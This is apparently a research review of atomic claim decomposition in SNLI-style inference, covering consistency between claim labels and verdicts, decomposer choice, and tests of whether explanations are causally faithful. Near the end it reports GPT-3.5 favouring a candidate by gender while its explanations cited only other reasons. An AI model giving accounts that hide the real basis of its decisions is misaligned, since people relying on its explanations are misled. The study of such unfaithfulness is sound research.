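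This agreement is good evidence that the errors are related, but not that the claim labels played any part in how the model reached its verdict. The errors could be related because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 pairs are so easy that both routes always succeed. On the other 250, suppose the verdict is right 135 times and the derived verdict 69 times, independently of each other, which matches GPT-4o's overall accuracy on both routes. Both would then be right on about 37 of the hard pairs and wrong on about 83. If they chose the same wrong label whenever both were wrong, they would agree on 870 of the 1,000 pairs, close to the observed 879. Consistency would be 89% on right verdicts and 72% on wrong ones, also close to the observed figures.

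The group sizes are hypothetical, and real difficulty varies more gradually, but the example shows that differences in difficulty between pairs could produce nearly all of the agreement without any link between the claim labels and the verdict. The assumption about wrong labels is fairly realistic, because a difficult pair often has only one tempting wrong answer. In the image version of the task, Vethiappan and colleagues found that models often confused neutral with the other two labels but rarely confused entailment with contradiction.

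Doubtful labels in SNLI would have the same effect as difficulty. If the annotators' majority label for a pair is questionable and a model's answer differs from it both times, both answers count as errors, and the errors agree with each other.

### What can a disagreement mean?

A model's claim labels may disagree with its verdict because the model reached the verdict without relying on the claims, for instance from the wording of the hypothesis alone. They may also disagree because taking a claim out of its sentence changed the question. Srikanth and Rudinger found several ways this can happen when they reviewed GPT-4o's inconsistent answers, though they don't report how often each occurred. Some claims replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "man" with "person", and models sometimes had trouble with this step. Others had a form that is rare in SNLI, such as "the thing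 the person is eating is a sandwich". Splitting a sentence into claims could also disrupt co-reference.

Workers wrote each SNLI hypothesis to fit a label, so whole hypotheses tend to express their labels strongly, and single claims usually less so. In another example, two young men climb a tree, and the hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing it to get down their Frisbee. One claim is "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree", which Srikanth and Rudinger label neutral. A model could reasonably call it entailed, since people rarely climb trees for no reason, but someone judging the whole hypothesis would hardly consider whether the climbers have a purpose.

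Some disagreement may also come from wording alone. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 reasoning problems and measured how often a model was right on one phrasing and wrong on another. No model they tested combined high accuracy with high consistency across phrasings. Srikanth and Rudinger did not run a similar check on SNLI, though it would be a useful baseline. If GPT-4o changed its verdict on one pair in ten when someone reworded the hypothesis, a good part of its 12.1% inconsistency could come from wording rather than from the claims.

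A disagreement is also not always a mistake, because claims that are each possible on their own can conflict when combined. If exactly one of the two sisters is swimming, for example, either could be the swimmer but not both. The consistency score counts all these cases the same way. Separating them would take further experiments, such as judging the claims together to restore their context or editing the premise to see which answers change.

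### Updates that strengthen or weaken a hypothesis

The strict rule used so far as a standard for consistency has no counterpart in defeasible inference, where new information can make a conclusion more or less likely. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned defeasible inference into a task for language models. In the SNLI part of its dataset, the premise leaves the hypothesis open, and a third sentence, the update, either strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. For example, people sitting around a rectangular table may be having a work meeting, but this becomes much less likely if we learn that they are toddlers.

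Srikanth and Rudinger split the hypotheses in this SNLI part's test set into claims. One of them labelled the effect of each update on each claim on a five-point scale, from −2 (strongly weakens) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (strongly strengthens). Of the 4,079 labels, 46% were positive, 31% negative and 23% zero. A second annotator labelled 100 of the same update-claim pairs, and the two sets of labels had a rank correlation of 0.79.

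In one example, a man with a mallet and chisel stands next to his abstract sculpture. The hypothesis is that he is trying to finish it for a church, and the update is that he has just taken his first strike against the granite.

| Atomic claim | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| The thing the person is trying to do is finish. | −1 |
| The thing the person is trying to finish is a sculpture. | +1 |
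| The sculpture is for a church. | 0 |

The correct verdict is that the update weakens the hypothesis, but the three labels add up to zero, so they don't determine it. To reach it, a judge has to decide that the evidence against finishing matters more than the evidence that he is working on a sculpture. The labels help show where the claims disagree, but not how much each claim matters.

### Critical claims

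Srikanth and Rudinger define the critical atom as the claim that an update affects most strongly in the same direction as the overall verdict. The critical claim for the sculptor is the one about finishing. For the hypothesis "A man in an orange vest stands on a dock", an update about purple yarn makes the color of the vest critical, one about folded legs makes standing critical, and one about a boat makes the dock critical. An update can have several critical claims if it affects them equally strongly. In 52% of cases, every valid claim was critical.

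They compared each model's verdicts with its judgements of the critical claims. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are smaller classifiers trained on this dataset, while the other six were prompted.

| Model | Verdicts correct | Critical claims correct | Verdict correct when critical claims are right | Verdict correct when critical claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 77.0% | 90.9% | 45.9% |
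| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.5% | 76.4% | 91.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.3% | 72.1% | 91.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 79.4% | 93.1% | 66.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.4% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% | 81.9% | 93.6% | 64.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.1% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 83.5% | 96.5% | 75.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to explanation. It shows how often a model's verdict was still correct when the model misjudged the claims that people considered decisive, which ranged from 44.9% to 75.5% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger take this as a reason to doubt that the models' reasoning is robust.

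RoBERTa had only two answers to choose from, "strengthens" and "weakens", so if its verdict always followed its label for the critical claim, a wrong label would always produce a wrong verdict and the last column would show 0%. If its verdict were unrelated to that label, the column would show its overall accuracy of 87.4%. Its 44.9% is about halfway between. GPT-4o's 75.5% is much closer to its overall accuracy of 92.6%, which suggests a weaker connection between its label and its verdict.

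That comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, because the prompted models could answer that the update had no effect on a claim, but had to choose a direction for the whole hypothesis. A model that found an effect too slight to count could answer "none" for the critical claim and still choose the right direction for the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger don't report how many of the wrong claim labels were "none" and how many gave the wrong direction, which would be the more serious conflict.

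Critical claims are also defined using human labels and the correct verdict, so a critical claim is the one that best explains the right answer to a person. A model may have reached that answer through another claim, or through several weak effects together. Srikanth and Rudinger suggest that such combined effects explain why models did better on whole hypotheses than on claims. GPT-4o, for instance, was right on 92.6% of hypotheses but 77.2% of all claims.

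### The same claim in different contexts

A model might also judge a claim well in one context and badly in another. In one of Srikanth and Rudinger's examples, the critical claim is "The people are tall". All the models recognised that being able to touch the top of a train supports this claim, but several failed when the evidence was long legs stepping across multiple logs at once.

To measure this, they grouped the examples that share a critical claim, which gave 349 groups. The largest, about whether some people are friends of another person, had 21 examples. Inferential consistency is the probability that a model gets two examples from the same group both right or both wrong. If θ is the model's accuracy within a group, the score is

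I = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

where E means the average over groups. The formula comes from the earlier work on paraphrases, with shared critical claims in place of shared meanings. It uses the model's verdicts on whole hypotheses, not its labels for the claims.

Suppose two models are tested on two groups of ten examples, one about whether people are tall and the other about whether they are friends. The first model gets eight right in each group, so θ = 0.8 both times and its score is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The second gets all ten right in the first group and six in the second, so its groups score 1 and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, for an average of 0.76. Both models are 80% accurate, but the second scores higher because all its errors are on one claim, so a high score can mean that a model is reliably wrong about something.

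The scores ranged from 74.5% for Llama 3 8B to 88.7% for GPT-4o and ranked the eight models in the same order as accuracy. This is partly because of how the score is defined. A model with accuracy A in every group has a score of A² + (1 − A)², which is 86.3% for GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.6%.

Small groups raise the score further, because squaring a group's accuracy also pairs each example with itself. If errors fell at random in groups of five, roughly the average size here, the expected score would be 1 − 1.6A(1 − A). This formula gives 89.0% for GPT-4o and 74.5% for Llama 3 8B, and is within half a point of the reported score for all eight models. The real groups vary in size and some examples belong to several, so the close match may be partly luck. Even so, the errors look scattered, and the scores give little reason to think that these models had mastered some claims across contexts but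 not others.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the SNLI consistency test on models from 2025 or 2026. The figures above are for long-outdated systems, and current models may well be more consistent. Several recent studies test related kinds of consistency.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 judge whether a reference supports an answer, either as a whole or with a list of claims. The study scored only the accuracy of the verdicts, not the claim lists, so it doesn't report how often the two agreed. The output format put the verdict before the lists of supported and unsupported claims, so a model that followed that order gave its verdict before writing any claims.

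A simpler test is whether a model rates a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts. In English, *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, compared with 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Strong recent models therefore seem to satisfy this constraint, at least when asked about explicit probabilities.

Models do less well when they have to act on a judgement about part of the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Although "conflicting" was one of the permitted verdicts, the models answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases. Xu then asked them in a fresh context whether the evidence had two sides. Two of the models passed the study's checks for this question, and each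 recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where it had given a one-sided verdict. No one has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, but errors in them wouldn't explain why a model's answer about the evidence disagrees with its own verdict.

A similar gap appears in defeasible reasoning. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used invented words so that models could not rely on remembered facts. After each new piece of information, a model answered whether a hypothesis held, and then whether the information had strengthened or weakened it. The most relevant cases are those where the model had answered that the hypothesis held and the new information then defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of these updates as weakening, but gave the correct verdict for only 20.3%. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The rules of these puzzles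 made "yes" wrong, although "weakening" and "yes" don't strictly contradict each other, since in everyday language a weakened hypothesis can still be true.

When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the update before asking for a verdict, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on that question fell from 97.0% to 26.4% in these cases. A model's labels for the parts may therefore depend on whether it has already given a verdict, which makes any single consistency figure hard to interpret. Without longer reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on default-rule puzzles when an update supported its belief than when one defeated it. Longer reasoning cut this gap to less than one point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but it had the widest gap between recognising a defeating update and changing its verdict.

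Two models can agree on most attributes of a pair of responses and still disagree about which response is better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 language models that chose the better of two responses and also judged the responses on separate attributes. Pairs of models that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute judgements, and pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. No strict rule determines how attribute judgements combine into a preference, so both models can be consistent while giving the attributes different weights. A list of attribute labels would also have to include those weights to explain such a choice.

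## How much depends on the way the sentence is split?

Srikanth and Rudinger tested all six models on claims that Llama 3 8B wrote. Another decomposer would have given the models different claims to label, so a reader could have seen a different explanation for the same verdict.

Decomposers can differ widely in how often they split SNLI's hypotheses. DecModel, which Huang used to build Atomic-SNLI, leaves most of them whole. Vethiappan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B for Atomic Visual Entailment, their system that judges SNLI hypotheses against photos instead of captions. Qwen2.5-32B returned more than one claim over three times as often as DecModel.

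| Claims per hypothesis | DecModel | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89.2% | 63.6% |
| Two | 9.0% | 31.8% |
| Three | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Four or more | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Llama 3 8B averaged at least 3.3 claims per hypothesis and sometimes wrote eight. For a hypothesis about two brothers climbing a tree to get their Frisbee down, it wrote both "There are people climbing" and "There are people climbing a tree". Qwen2.5-32B was prompted not to write a general claim alongside a more specific one about the same event, to use the fewest claims needed, and to keep the subject, verb and object of an event together.

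Under those rules, "two men cut grass by hand" would probably stay whole. A decomposer that splits more readily might return "two men cut grass" and "they cut it by hand", and the premise about the father, daughter and lawn mower contradicts both. The strict rule gives the verdict "contradiction" for the single claim, these two claims and the six in Llama's list, but the explanations differ. The single claim adds nothing to the verdict, the two claims show that no part of the hypothesis is supported, and the six show it as two-thirds supported.

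### One claim per logical conjunct

Llama's lists are long because of the notation behind Srikanth and Rudinger's examples, which is called neo-Davidsonian event semantics. In this notation, the formula for "The juggler performs at a party" joins five conditions with "and", and the decomposer turns each condition into a short sentence. Adding "outdoors" to the sentence would add a sixth condition and so another claim.

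In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) combined this notation with Bertrand Russell's idea that the most basic facts each give a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. They split 21 example sentences by hand on these principles and had GPT-3.5 imitate the results.

They compared the event-based method with other decomposers on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. Per biography, the event-based method produced an average of 42.3 claims that the original sentences supported, while a prompt from an earlier dataset, WiCE, produced 20.0. The worked examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than the instructions, since two prompts with different instructions but the same examples both produced about 32.

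Even the event-based method did not produce the smallest possible claims, so "atomic" describes where a particular decomposer stops splitting. In one sentence, Alfred Hitchcock "passed away on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California". No decomposer separated the month, day and year, or wrote a claim saying only that he passed away.

The method also fails whenever a sentence does not imply one of its parts, because a conjunction entails each of its conjuncts. For example, "A boy holds a toy gun" doesn't imply that the thing he holds is a gun. *EAT* (2019) describes this limit for a related way of representing meaning. *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2018) explains that "every", like negation, "or" and "if", needs a logical operator beyond "and", so all four cause trouble for a plain list of claims.

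### Measures of a good split

Wanner and colleagues rank decomposers by DecompScore, the average number of claims per passage that the original text supports. The score favours fine splits by design. In *DecMetrics*, Huang objects that a decomposer could raise its score by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly, and that the score doesn't measure whether the claims leave anything out.

Huang's alternative has three parts. Completeness is the probability that the claims together support the original, and correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. The third, semantic entropy, penalises overlap. It groups claims if one supports another, then calculates

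−Σ p log p

where p is the share of claims in each group. A sentence left whole scores 0, and two unrelated claims score 0.69.

The six lawn mower claims fall into roughly two groups. Two claims are about the people, and they belong together because "two people who are men" implies "two people". The other four are about the cutting and are linked in a similar way. The entropy of this grouping is about 0.64, so semantic entropy ranks the list slightly below a pair of unrelated claims. DecompScore would count six claims for the list and two for the pair.

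Huang trained DecModel with the sum of the three scores as its reward. A perfect split into two unrelated claims would earn 2.69 and an unsplit sentence would earn about 2, so the reward does not explain why DecModel leaves most SNLI hypotheses whole. The specialised classifier used for the scores was 99.1% accurate on test examples made the same way as its training data, but 83.3% on SNLI, where a general inference model reached 94.9%.

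Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, use four measures:

- Semantic-F1 compares the claims with a reference split by their similarity in meaning.
- Entity preservation is the share of names, dates and numbers that survive in at least one claim.
- The atomicity violation rate is the share of claims that a grammatical check finds could be split further.
- The repetition rate is the share of claims that nearly duplicate another.

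Semantic-F1 lets several claims match the same reference claim. Tran and colleagues chose this because strict one-to-one matching would penalise a decomposer that turned two reference claims into five good ones. That is reasonable, but the score then can't be used to decide whether two or five is the right number. Their atomicity check mainly tests for a second clause, so "two men cut grass by hand" would pass as a single atomic claim, although the event-based method splits it into six.

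The way people split sentences isn't a fixed standard either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT split 48 of those more finely.

Some evidence suggests that a good decomposer's mistakes do little harm. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 splits and found problems in 11. Correcting these changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. But the corrections were all made within one style of splitting, and switching to another style could have a larger effect.

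### What a claim loses outside its sentence

A fine split can also remove information that a judge needs. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that claims can be "too atomic". In one example, a text asserts that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" in the claim isn't enough, because a checker could match the claim to someone else with that name.

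Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular" facts, which identify the people and events in a claim while adding as little as possible. Among the rewordings that make the claim unambiguous, they prefer the one that the most documents would support. By this standard, a claim about Ann Jansson should call her "the Swedish footballer" but leave out her date of birth, because the checker would have to verify the date too and many articles about her don't mention it.

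Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A judgement counted as correct only if it agreed with human annotators and relied on the right person's article. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare claims, 74.7% for molecular ones, and 76.2% with a simpler prompt that added context more freely. On claims the annotators marked as unsupported, molecular wording raised accuracy from 22.4% to only 38.8%.

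Adding context to a claim can make it harder to verify. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten as a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If the source gives the date but does not describe the album as a compilation, a checker may reject the whole claim. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims had this problem, depending on the prompt.

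The same trade-off affects entailment labels. The claim "There are two people who are men" leaves open which people it describes. "The two people cutting grass by hand are men" is clearer, but if it is labelled a contradiction, the reader can no longer tell whether the conflict is about the people's sex or how they cut the grass.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, try to avoid this by giving the checker both the bare claim and the version with context, and asking it to judge only the bare claim. In one example, the bare claim was that "he", the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, began his wrestling career. The version with context wrongly named another wrestler. The checker rejected that version when given it alone, but accepted the bare claim when given both.

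On the same set of biographies, the share of supported claims ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how the researchers split the text, restored the context and checked the claims. With one decomposer, showing the checker each claim both with and without its restored context, rather than the bare claim alone, reversed 17% of its judgements, nearly always from unsupported to supported. These figures show how sensitive the labels are to the method, but not which method is most accurate.

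### Judging claims alone and together

Atomic Visual Entailment tests the effect of context more directly. Vethiappan and colleagues compared four ways of judging a hypothesis against a photo, using two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, without training either.

| Method | What the model receives with the photo | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hypothesis | The hypothesis | 75.4% |
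| Claims together | All the claims in one query, as parts of one hypothesis | 75.7% |
| Model's own split | The hypothesis, with an instruction to split it and label the claims | 76.5% |
| Claims alone | One claim per query, with the strict rule applied afterwards | About 74.4% |

The last figure comes from the 468 pairs that judging claims alone recovered and the 644 it lost, a net loss of 176. Most of that net loss probably came from the 36% of hypotheses that the decomposer had split. If the decomposer copied the others unchanged, both methods gave the model the same text and should have produced the same answer. In that case, judging claims alone changed whether the verdict was right for about 17% of the split hypotheses and lowered accuracy on them by nearly three points.

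Vethiappan and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the claims keep their context. There is a clear loss when the model judges each claim alone, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible causes: the model lacks the rest of the hypothesis, and the strict rule lets one wrong label decide the verdict.

The evidence that splitting helps is weaker. The gains over judging the whole hypothesis were 0.3 and 1.1 points, and the prompt's wording often had a larger effect. A more structured prompt raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on claims judged together from 71.6% to 74.5%, but lowered InternVL3's accuracy on whole hypotheses from 75.2% to 72.3%.

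### A justification attached after the verdict

Each model uses the first three methods with two prompts per method, and the system combines the resulting 12 answers for each pair into a final verdict. Taking the most common label gave 76.9% accuracy. Vethiappan and colleagues reached 80.3% by training a small classifier on the pattern of answers.

The classifier receives the 12 labels, the models' scores for each possible label, a record of which answers agree, the number of claims, and the lengths of the hypothesis and claims. It doesn't receive the photo, the text of the hypothesis or claims, or the models' written justifications.

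The system looks for a justification only after the classifier has chosen a label. From the answers with that label, it selects the one whose model gave the label the highest score and presents that answer's justification. If no answer has the chosen label, the system returns the label without a justification.

For the hypothesis "Two girls are handing out literature and balloons", the 12 answers split evenly, with four for each label. The classifier correctly chose entailment, but the system could have justified either of the other labels with just as many answers.

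Vethiappan and colleagues write that the selected prediction "carries the reasoning that produced it". That may be true of the model's answer, but the final verdict came from a classifier that never received the reasoning. They acknowledge that the classifier's individual decisions are not directly interpretable. Claim labels have an even weaker connection to the verdict, because the classifier receives the overall label of each answer but not the labels of its claims, and the selected answer may come from a prompt that didn't use claims.

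The system also marks the part of the photo that a phrase from the justification describes. Its first choice of region was right in 83.7% of the cases where human annotations allowed a comparison. This tests whether the system can find the object named in the justification. It doesn't show that the object affected the verdict.

### The best size of claim depends on the checker

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found no single size of claim that suited every model and so would be a natural choice for explanations. They built claims containing up to 16 pieces of information and measured each model's confidence when checking them, defined as the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". When the models could retrieve evidence, a version of Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one piece of information, an older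 Llama model about claims with two, and a small model trained for fact-checking about claims with four.

The checker's confidence correlated strongly with its accuracy overall (0.88), but the claim size that made it most confident was not always the size at which it was most accurate. Lu and colleagues trained a decomposer to split claims in whatever way raised the checker's confidence. In one test on ChatGPT's text, this decomposer produced the highest confidence of the five they compared but the lowest accuracy, 65% compared with 81% to 89% for the others.

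Lu and colleagues also cite a finding from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) that splitting helps weaker checkers more than stronger ones. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports compatible results. Splitting claims into two to four parts barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised checkers.

Splitting can also make results worse. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into sub-questions lowered performance, mainly because some drew the model towards side issues. Splitting too little can let unsupported claims through. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a checker that accepted statements with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a clear benefit from splitting only when each claim came with its own evidence.

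### Does any split match the model's own units?

None of these studies examines whether or how a model divides a sentence internally. The quality measures compare claims with the original text or with a reference split. Lu and colleagues' experiments test the checker itself, but on text that a decomposer has already split. A model may be most confident about claims with two pieces of information even if it doesn't divide longer sentences into units of that size.

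Even when a model splits a sentence into claims itself, the list may reflect the prompt as much as the way the model processes the sentence. Wanner and colleagues' comparison of decomposers suggests that the examples in a prompt strongly influence how finely a model splits a sentence.

When a model judges the whole hypothesis in a separate query, the choice of decomposer can't affect how the model reaches its verdict. The lists of one, two and six claims for the lawn mower pair don't necessarily conflict, since a coarse and a fine description can both fit the same process. Choosing between them as explanations would require evidence about the model's computation, which a decomposer can't provide because it uses only the text of the hypothesis.

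The problem does not arise when a program computes the verdict from the claim labels, because the system then uses those claims to reach it. Changing the decomposer creates a different system, which may give different verdicts.

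## Do the claim labels cause the verdict?

A model's claim labels can agree with its verdict simply because both are easy to get right on some pairs and hard on others. To find out whether the labels produced the verdict, a researcher has to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

Two kinds of edit can be used to test claim labels. A hypothesis edit removes or replaces a claim in the hypothesis, and the model then judges the new hypothesis. A label edit leaves the premise and hypothesis unchanged, but changes a label after the model has written it and before the model gives its verdict. In each case, the strict rule predicts the verdict that should follow the edit.

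### Editing the hypothesis

In the lawn mower pair, the hypothesis "two men cut grass by hand" conflicts with the premise over both the men and the method.

Deleting "by hand" leaves "two men cut grass". If the labels explain the verdict, the verdict should stay at contradiction, because the father and daughter are still not two men. It should also stay at contradiction if "men" is changed to "people" instead, because "by hand" still conflicts with the mower. A researcher who tried only these two edits would see no change and might wrongly conclude that neither claim mattered.

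The verdict here is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient reason. The "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails in such cases. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) addresses this problem in formal argumentation and allows an intervention to change several elements at once.

Editing both claims works here too, because the result, "two people cut grass", does not conflict with the premise. The table shows the verdicts to expect from models that rely on different parts of the hypothesis, assuming they treat riding a mower as cutting grass.

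| Hypothesis | Relies on both conflicts | Relies only on "men" | Relies only on "by hand" | Relies on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two men cut grass by hand | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Two men cut grass | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Two people cut grass by hand | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
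| Two people cut grass | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |

All four models could produce the same six claim labels when asked about each claim separately, so we can distinguish them only by using the edits.

A researcher doesn't need to test all 64 subsets of six claims. Many can't be tested anyway, because removing "there are two people" also removes "there are two people who are men". For a contradiction verdict, it is enough to remove all the contradicted claims together, which should change the verdict, and then restore them one at a time, which should bring the contradiction verdict back.

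The same difficulty arises in research on written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step hardly ever had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Its main experiments therefore keep only a chosen set of steps and test whether that set is sufficient. Sun makes a related point that scoring each word's importance separately misses the influence words have in combination.

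Deleting a claim can't test an entailment verdict. If the premise entails every claim, it also entails the remaining claims, so the strict rule always predicts no change. The researcher has to replace a claim instead, for example by changing "two people" to "three people". Deletion is also impossible when a hypothesis has only one claim, as most do in Huang's test set.

A model could also pass by reacting only to the wording of the hypothesis. If it had learned that "by hand" is common in contradictions, it would give the verdicts in the "by hand" column without using the premise. Changing the premise would reveal this. If the new premise describes two men trimming a lawn with shears, the original hypothesis should become an entailment, but a model that reacts only to "by hand" will still answer "contradiction".

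Some verdicts change after any rewording, so the test also needs a control in which the researcher rephrases the hypothesis without changing its claims.

Editing the hypothesis shows which content the verdict depends on, but not whether the model labels that content as a step towards its verdict. A model that judges every hypothesis correctly will pass all these tests, even if it doesn't process the claims separately.

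The model's mistakes are therefore more informative than its correct labels. Suppose it wrongly labels a claim as contradicted, and its verdict changes when an edit removes that claim. An accurate judge would not behave like this, so the result connects the verdict to the model's own label. The connection could still be indirect, because a single misreading of the premise might have caused both the label and the verdict.

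### Editing a label the model has written

A label edit is possible only if the model writes its claim labels before its verdict, in the same answer.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal from explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the reasoning the model wrote. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model reached its decision. Claim labels from separate queries can have only explanatory faithfulness.

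For the lawn mower pair, the model has written four entailment labels and two contradiction labels. The researcher changes one or both of the contradiction labels and lets the model continue from there.

| Edit | Model applies the strict rule | Model copies the most common label | Model ignores the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contradiction becomes entailment | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
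| Both become entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Both become neutral | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |

Changing both labels to neutral distinguishes all three possibilities, whereas changing both to entailment can't distinguish applying the rule from copying.

Copying is a concern in such tests. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) edits the reasoning of models that choose movements, and notes that a model might just copy a phrase such as "turn right". As a check, it keeps the scene description plausible and reverses only the conclusion about direction. Performance still falls, though slightly less than with the original edit. But the reversed text still contains a direction to copy, so this check is weaker than one where the copied word and the implied answer differ.

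If the verdict changes to match the edited labels, the written labels can determine it. But in the original answer, the model may have reached its verdict directly from the two texts instead. The test also doesn't show whether the model chose its original labels to match a verdict it had already reached.

A verdict that doesn't match the edited labels is also ambiguous, because the model may not have used its labels, or it may have detected that the edited ones were false.

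Nobody appears to have published either test on entailment, neutral and contradiction labels for atomic claims. The closest evidence comes from experiments on written explanations, answers to sub-questions and steps of reasoning.

### Written explanations of inference verdicts

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) used formal logic to derive altered hypotheses from a written explanation, so that researchers could check the model's predictions on them. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced two tests and applied them to versions of the small language model T5-base trained on e-SNLI and two other datasets.

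One test inserts words into the input until the prediction changes, then checks whether the new explanation includes any of them. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "a tall person in a suit". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the prediction from neutral to contradiction, but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

Atanasova and colleagues inserted words at four positions in each input, trying four candidates at each position. The candidates came from a trained editor in one version of the test and were random adjectives and adverbs in another. Together, the two versions changed the prediction for 61% to 67% of e-SNLI pairs, depending on how the explanation model was trained. In 49% to 58% of those cases, the explanation left out the inserted words.

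The other test builds a new input from the explanation. For a neutral pair about people outside a building, the explanation was that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the model's prediction changed from neutral to entailment. They could rebuild inputs for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs. According to the paper's results table, the prediction changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all pairs, or roughly a fifth of the pairs they rebuilt.

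These figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful because, as Atanasova and colleagues point out, an explanation can leave out the inserted word and still give another genuine reason. An insertion might also shift the model's attention to a different part of the input, although they expect this to be rare.

A list of claim labels would pass the word-insertion test too easily. A complete list covers every part of the hypothesis, so it would include "blue" whether or not that word affected the verdict. Siegel and colleagues describe the same problem with written explanations, where a model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input. They also check inserted words that made no difference, because a good explanation should mention words more often when they changed the prediction than when they didn't. An equivalent test for claim labels would check whether the labels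 predict which edits change the verdict.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters on e-SNLI and two other datasets, using 20,000 insertions per dataset. Larger and more accurate models were more faithful on every measure they considered.

Large models still failed in individual cases. In one e-SNLI premise, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. When the word "greyish" was added before "building", it gave entailment a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but that reason applied equally to the original premise.

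In a more recent experiment, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models rewrite an input to change their own prediction and then classify the new version. On e-SNLI, the success rate rose from 20% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. This is weak evidence that large models can identify the basis for their own decisions, because a model that is good at the task can write a contradicted hypothesis without information about how it classified the original.

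The choice of faithfulness measure also matters. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness scores to select explanations for prompts, on datasets including e-SNLI. They found that such scores can disagree substantially, and that this affected which explanations were selected.

### The causal effect of a concept

Inserting a word tests a detail that wasn't in the original question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the effect of the details already there, which is closer to what a claim label is supposed to explain.

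In their opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better of two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 still preferred the woman, who was now the other candidate, in 70% of trials. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

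To measure this systematically, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

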